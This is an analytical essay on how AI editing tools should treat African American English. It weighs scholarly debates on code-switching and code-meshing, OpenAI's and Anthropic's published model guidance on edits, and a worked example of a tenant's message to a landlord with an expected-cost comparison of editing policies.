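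Delpit wanted students to keep their home language. In one of her examples, a Native Alaskan teacher filled half a bulletin board with the students' own English, under the heading "Our Heritage Language," and the other half with "Formal English" equivalents. The teacher told the class that they needed formal English because people would judge them by it. Delpit also wanted students to learn that the rules of formal English are arbitrary and reflect who has power. A chatbot that silently turns a student's draft letter into standard English makes the letter acceptable but doesn't teach the student the rules or the reason for them.

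The literary theorist Stanley Fish was blunter in a series of 2009 New York Times columns, advising writing teachers to clear their minds of the 1974 resolution and arguing that nobody weakens a power structure by becoming vulnerable to its prejudices. Rawlins and Perry (2019), in *Teaching Translingual*, pair these columns with a reply by the rhetoric scholar Vershawn Ashanti Young and note that Fish is known for a theory of interpretive communities, groups whose shared background shapes how they read. On that theory, how well a sentence works depends on who is reading it. This can support Fish's advice about employers, but it also supports leaving a message to a friend unedited.

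Young wrote the reply largely in AAE. In the passage quoted in University of Iowa Libraries' *Should Writers Use They Own English?* (2016), Young denies that anybody's dialect makes them vulnerable to prejudice: "It be the way folks with some power perceive other people's language." Young's alternative is code-meshing, combining varieties in one text instead of switching between them. In an article against code-switching, Young (2009) describes code-meshing as "copping enough standard English to really make yo' AAE be Da Bomb." The article also criticizes two writers of teaching materials who drew their examples from AAE but advised teachers not to mention race.

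Young is probably right about where the prejudice comes from, but Fish could reply that knowing this doesn't help an applicant whom an employer has just rejected. Young's own essays are also a favorable case for code-meshing, because their readers know that a professor wrote them and could have used standard English. A tenant who mixes varieties of English in a complaint cannot count on the landlord to see it as a choice.

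Baker-Bell (2020), a scholar of language and literacy, rejects even respectful lessons in code-switching if they treat AAE only as a bridge to standard English and don't address why students of color have to switch. Her book *Linguistic Justice*, also from 2020, contrasts three kinds of teaching. According to a review, *Countering anti-Black linguistic racism through critical awareness, agency, and solidarity*, the first rejects AAE as deficient, the second encourages students to code-switch to avoid discrimination and gain opportunities, and the third, Baker-Bell's own, aims to undermine the racism behind negative judgments of AAE. Delpit falls between the last two, since she wanted students to learn the code and understand whose code it was.

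Baker-Bell doubts that standard English protects Black people at all. She points out that Eric Garner was speaking it when he said he couldn't breathe, as a New York police officer choked him to death in 2014. His death shows that standard English does not guarantee safety, but it can still help in smaller matters. Employers hired the jobseekers more often after software corrected their profiles, for example. Baker-Bell could accept that and still object that the people who face the prejudice have to do all the adapting.

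Her view has influenced the profession. In July 2020 the organization behind the 1974 resolution, with Young as its chair, issued a demand for "Black Linguistic Justice" that called on teachers to stop teaching Black students to code-switch. Perryman-Clark (2021) reviewed Baker-Bell's book in *Does the Universe Tilt to the Side of Linguistic Justice?*, an essay subtitled "When, Where, and How?" Developers of writing tools face the same practical question, because they have to choose what the tool does when a user presses the button.

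Nelson Flores and Jonathan Rosa (2015), in *Undoing Appropriateness*, argue that listeners may hear racialized speakers as deficient even when they use the same forms that sound normal, or inventive, coming from privileged White people. Racialized speakers are people whom others see first as members of a race. Rosa and Flores (2023), in *Rethinking Language Barriers & Social Justice from a Raciolinguistic Perspective*, criticize both people who want minorities to assimilate and people who want many language varieties to flourish for treating speakers' language as the thing that needs fixing.

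If this were always true, standardizing a Black tenant's email would not help the tenant. The evidence partly supports this argument. Most of King's listeners thought the Black professor had no college degree, even when the professor spoke mainstream English. But participants in McCluney's experiments rated a Black colleague who code-switched as more professional. Changing one's language seems to help somewhat, though less than teachers who recommend it may promise. Writing also differs from speech because the reader may not know the writer's race, and in a message from a stranger, the dialect may reveal it.

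### What the makers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, covers some of this. Under the heading "Avoid overstepping," OpenAI instructs a model that is transforming a text to change only what the request covers. In a chat, the model may tell the user that other changes seem warranted. If another program will use the output, the model should make the requested change without comment.

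In OpenAI's example, a user asks the model only to label the types of data in computer code that contains a bug. The right response in a chat is to add the labels and point out the bug without fixing it. By the same logic, a model asked to correct the spelling in an AAE message should correct the spelling, keep the grammar, and at most mention that some readers expect standard English. However, if the same model runs in an app with a "fix" button that shows only the finished text, the user won't see that remark unless the app's developer chooses to display it.

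The rule is less useful for common requests such as "improve this," because the user hasn't specified what should stay the same. In these cases, OpenAI wants the model to infer the user's intent from the context and any earlier conversations. If the intent is still unclear, the model should make a safe guess, state its assumptions or ask. It should also assume that users want what "an average, reasonable human being" would want, and avoid trivial questions.

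That assumption is risky for people who speak a minority dialect. If most users who ask for an improvement want standard English, a model that follows the average will standardize everyone's writing, even when the writer chose a dialect on purpose. But OpenAI says that such assumptions must never override explicit or implicit instructions. A message written consistently in AAE could count as an implicit instruction to keep it that way, though OpenAI gives no such example.

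OpenAI also wants responses and "embedded content" to have correct spelling, grammar and punctuation, and does not define correct grammar. A model could take this to mean that any email it returns should be in standard English. But this rule is a guideline, the lowest of OpenAI's five levels of authority. The rule against unrequested changes is one level higher, so it should take precedence if the two conflict.

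OpenAI's rules on imitation mostly concern the model's own voice. The model should sound professional by default, but if a user opens with "yooooooooo", it should reply "Yo! What's up?" In voice conversations, it should not adopt an accent unless the user asks for one, so switching to a Nepalese accent to answer a question about Mount Everest is a violation. It is also a violation to explain cloud computing in an exaggerated Mexican accent with a tortilla factory as the example, even if the user asked for the accent. OpenAI also considers it presumptuous to suggest recipes based on the culture implied by a user's clothes.

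OpenAI's style rules have no equivalent of the voice rules for written dialect. Extending the voice rules to writing would require a model not to start using AAE because it has guessed that the user is Black, and not to exaggerate the dialect when a user asks for it. This would address much of the discomfort Black Americans described after reading ChatGPT's imitations, but not the objection of someone who doesn't want a machine to use the dialect at all.

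OpenAI has since revised the document. The changes from December 2025 and August 2026 listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) include new guidance on teenagers, false premises and the limits of a model's abilities, but none concerns editing. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the document as a target for OpenAI's models rather than a claim that they already meet it, so a rule against overstepping is not evidence that a given model follows it.

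Anthropic gives Claude broader guidance in *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026). The company asks Claude to interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally," to attend to people's underlying goals and unstated standards, and to respect their right to make their own decisions. In a passage on pluralism, it asks Claude to help people on their own terms and to be wary of "homogenizing or flattening the world's diversity."

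These principles do not mention dialect, and they can support different edits of the same message. For a letter to a landlord, unstated standards are a reason to use standard English, while wariness of flattening is a reason to leave the user's dialect alone. Respect for the user's decisions helps only if the user has made one. The passage on diversity does cover a risk that OpenAI's rules on editing leave out, which is that edits that suit each user can still make everyone's writing more alike when millions of people accept them.

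The products offer some control over style, but much of it applies to how the chatbot talks. ChatGPT users can choose a base style and tone and adjust its warmth and use of emoji. Since May 2026 ChatGPT has put drafts in separate "writing blocks" within the conversation. Neither feature records how the user writes. In November 2024 Anthropic added a feature that comes closer, which builds a custom style for Claude from writing samples people upload. Google announced in 2025 that Gmail would suggest replies based on a person's past emails and matched to their usual tone.

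Writing samples have an advantage over guessing a user's background, because the model can copy how this person writes instead of what it associates with a group. But the result depends on which texts are chosen. If someone has code-switched into standard English in every work email for ten years, a tool that learned from those emails would reproduce their professional style accurately but would not learn how they write to a sister.

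### One message, two readers

Suppose an AAE speaker types: "The heat be going out at night and ain't nobody came to fix it. Call me tomorow." The message has one spelling mistake. The habitual *be* means the heat fails regularly, and "ain't nobody came" means nobody has come. The writer might send this to a friend or to the landlord. The table shows what four policies could produce.

| Policy | Possible result | What the tool has to guess |
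|---|---|---|
| Standardize | "The heat keeps going out at night, and nobody has come to fix it. Call me tomorrow." | That the writer wants standard English |
| Mirror the dialect | "The heat be cuttin off at night and ain't nobody came to fix it. Hit me up tomorrow." | That the writer speaks AAE, and how much of it they would use here |
| Change as little as possible | "The heat be going out at night and ain't nobody came to fix it. Call me tomorrow." | Which unusual forms are mistakes |
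| Offer two versions | The first and third results, with the changed words marked | Very little, but the writer has to choose |

Standardizing is right if the writer asked for a professional message to the landlord. The main risk is mistranslation. "The heat is going out at night" could describe a problem that has just started, and a landlord who reads it that way may wait to see whether it happens again. A model that misreads the double negative could even write that someone has come. The writer might not catch either mistake, because both sentences would look correct, and the developer would probably never hear about it. The writer would be left with a cold apartment and a misleading record of the complaint.

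In a message to a friend, the same edit goes well beyond a request to check the spelling. Done once, it does little harm, because the friend will understand the message and may only wonder why it sounds stiff. It matters more when a phone does this to every message, which some of the people Basoah and colleagues interviewed complained about.

Mirroring is also a mistake, because the writer's sentences are already in AAE and don't need to sound more like it. In the table, the tool has dropped a *g* and added slang that the writer didn't use. The friend and the landlord would both assume the writer chose this wording. The friend might put it down to a strange mood, and the landlord might find it rude. The tool can also guess the writer's identity wrong. Many White Southerners use double negation, and although the habitual *be* is stronger evidence of AAE, the writer could be quoting a neighbor.

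A tool does need some policy on dialect when the writer asks for a new sentence, such as one saying that the children can't sleep. Often the simplest solution is to use wording that AAE and standard English share. "My kids can't sleep" is ordinary in both, so it fits the message without any imitation of dialect. This works for short additions, but it would be much harder to sustain across a whole page, because avoiding every distinctive feature of AAE would produce standard English.

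Changing as little as possible suits the friend. It doesn't require guessing who the writer is, but the tool has to recognize "be going out" as AAE grammar and not as a missing *will*. Some forms are ambiguous. "He don't call back" might be dialect that the writer wants to keep, or a mistake that someone still learning English would like to correct. A tool that keeps "he don't" to respect the writer's dialect gives poor help to a learner who asked for a grammar check.

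A minimal edit to a tenant's message leaves the tenant exposed to any prejudice the landlord has. In the 1990s the linguist John Baugh telephoned landlords about advertised apartments in AAE, Chicano English and standard English. In mostly White areas, he got fewer appointments when he used either minority dialect. Baugh called as a stranger looking for a home, whereas a landlord who already knows the tenant may have formed an opinion that no rewording will change, as Flores and Rosa would expect. The tenant still bears the risk of a minimal edit, but the message keeps the tenant's own words and describes the problem accurately.

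Offering two versions reduces the guessing, and marking the changes lets the writer catch a mistranslation. The tool could add a note that it translated "be going out" as "keeps going out," which the writer can quickly confirm. This approach also comes closest to what Delpit wanted from teachers, because the writer can see which forms the formal version uses. Comparing two drafts takes time and attention, which is reasonable for a letter about repairs but tiresome for someone sending dozens of texts a day.

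Labeling one version "original" and the other "corrected" implies that the writer's wording is wrong, the same judgment people saw in the red line under their names. "Your wording" and "standard English" would describe the two texts without that judgment. Even with neutral labels, people in a hurry may tend to accept whichever version comes first, so the order also acts as a default.

### When deferring and helping conflict

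Deferring to a user can mean following their request or keeping their style, and much of the apparent conflict between deference and helpfulness comes from confusing the two. A tool helps by doing what the user asked. If the tenant asks for a professional letter, a tool that keeps the AAE follows the tenant's style but not the request. Keeping the AAE is both deferential and helpful when the tenant asks for a spelling check before texting a friend.

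A conflict arises when the request is vague and the reader matters, as when the tenant pastes in the message and writes only "fix this for my landlord." "Fix" could mean the spelling or the whole manner, but mentioning the landlord suggests that the tenant is thinking about how the message will come across. An app that can return only one text has to choose between the standard version and a lightly corrected original. In a chat, a safe response would be to give the standard version, point out the change of dialect, and include the other version below it.

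Which side depends on how likely the writer is to want standard English and how bad each mistake would be. Call the probability *p*. Then, for a single message,

expected cost of leaving the dialect = *p* × cost of dialect the writer wanted changed

expected cost of standardizing = (1 − *p*) × cost of a change the writer did not want

In Sandoval's survey, 72 of 104 Black Americans wanted email autocomplete always to use standard English, and 22 of 104 wanted this for text messages. These shares give rough values of *p* of 0.69 for email and 0.21 for texts. If both mistakes are equally bad, the tool should standardize emails, because leaving the dialect in would be a mistake about 69% of the time and standardizing it about 31%. It should leave the dialect in text messages, where those figures are about 21% and 79%.

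The answer for email changes if the mistakes are not equally bad. A writer can see their own dialect on the screen, but may not notice that a rewrite has altered their meaning. If an unwanted change is three times as bad as failing to make a wanted one, standardizing an email has an expected harm of 0.31 × 3 = 0.93, compared with 0.69 for leaving it alone. Showing both versions adds reading time to every message, but it is the best choice if that burden is below 0.69 on the same scale. These numbers are illustrations, since the survey was about autocomplete and nobody has measured how bad each outcome is. They show why one default for all kinds of writing is hard to defend, and why looking only at what most users want can give the wrong answer.

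A writer's own goals can also conflict. An applicant may want a cover letter that sounds like them and also gives them the best chance of an interview. Where conventional writing improves the odds, as it did slightly for freelancers' profiles, no edit can fully do both. A tool can point out the conflict and let the applicant decide how much to give up. OpenAI's rules allow this, since a model should briefly mention when a request works against the user's longer-term goals and then respect the user's decision.

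The commercial models that van Nuenen tested changed most style markers even when asked to preserve the author's voice, which is a failure to follow instructions. Developers could also let users save specific preferences, such as "never change my grammar in texts, use standard English with my landlord," so that they don't have to repeat them.

The hardest conflict is between the interests of one user and those of everyone else who shares the dialect. If every tenant's complaint arrives in standard English, landlords will get used to that, and a complaint in AAE will stand out more than it does now. Baker-Bell's criticism of code-switching lessons applies here, because each conversion is sensible but together they leave landlords' attitudes unchanged. Yet a tool that kept the AAE against the tenant's wishes would burden one person with a broken heater for the sake of a change that might benefit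 others later. Teachers can at least discuss that trade-off with students, who can refuse it. A program that edits the message without asking gives the tenant no such chance, whichever variety it chooses.
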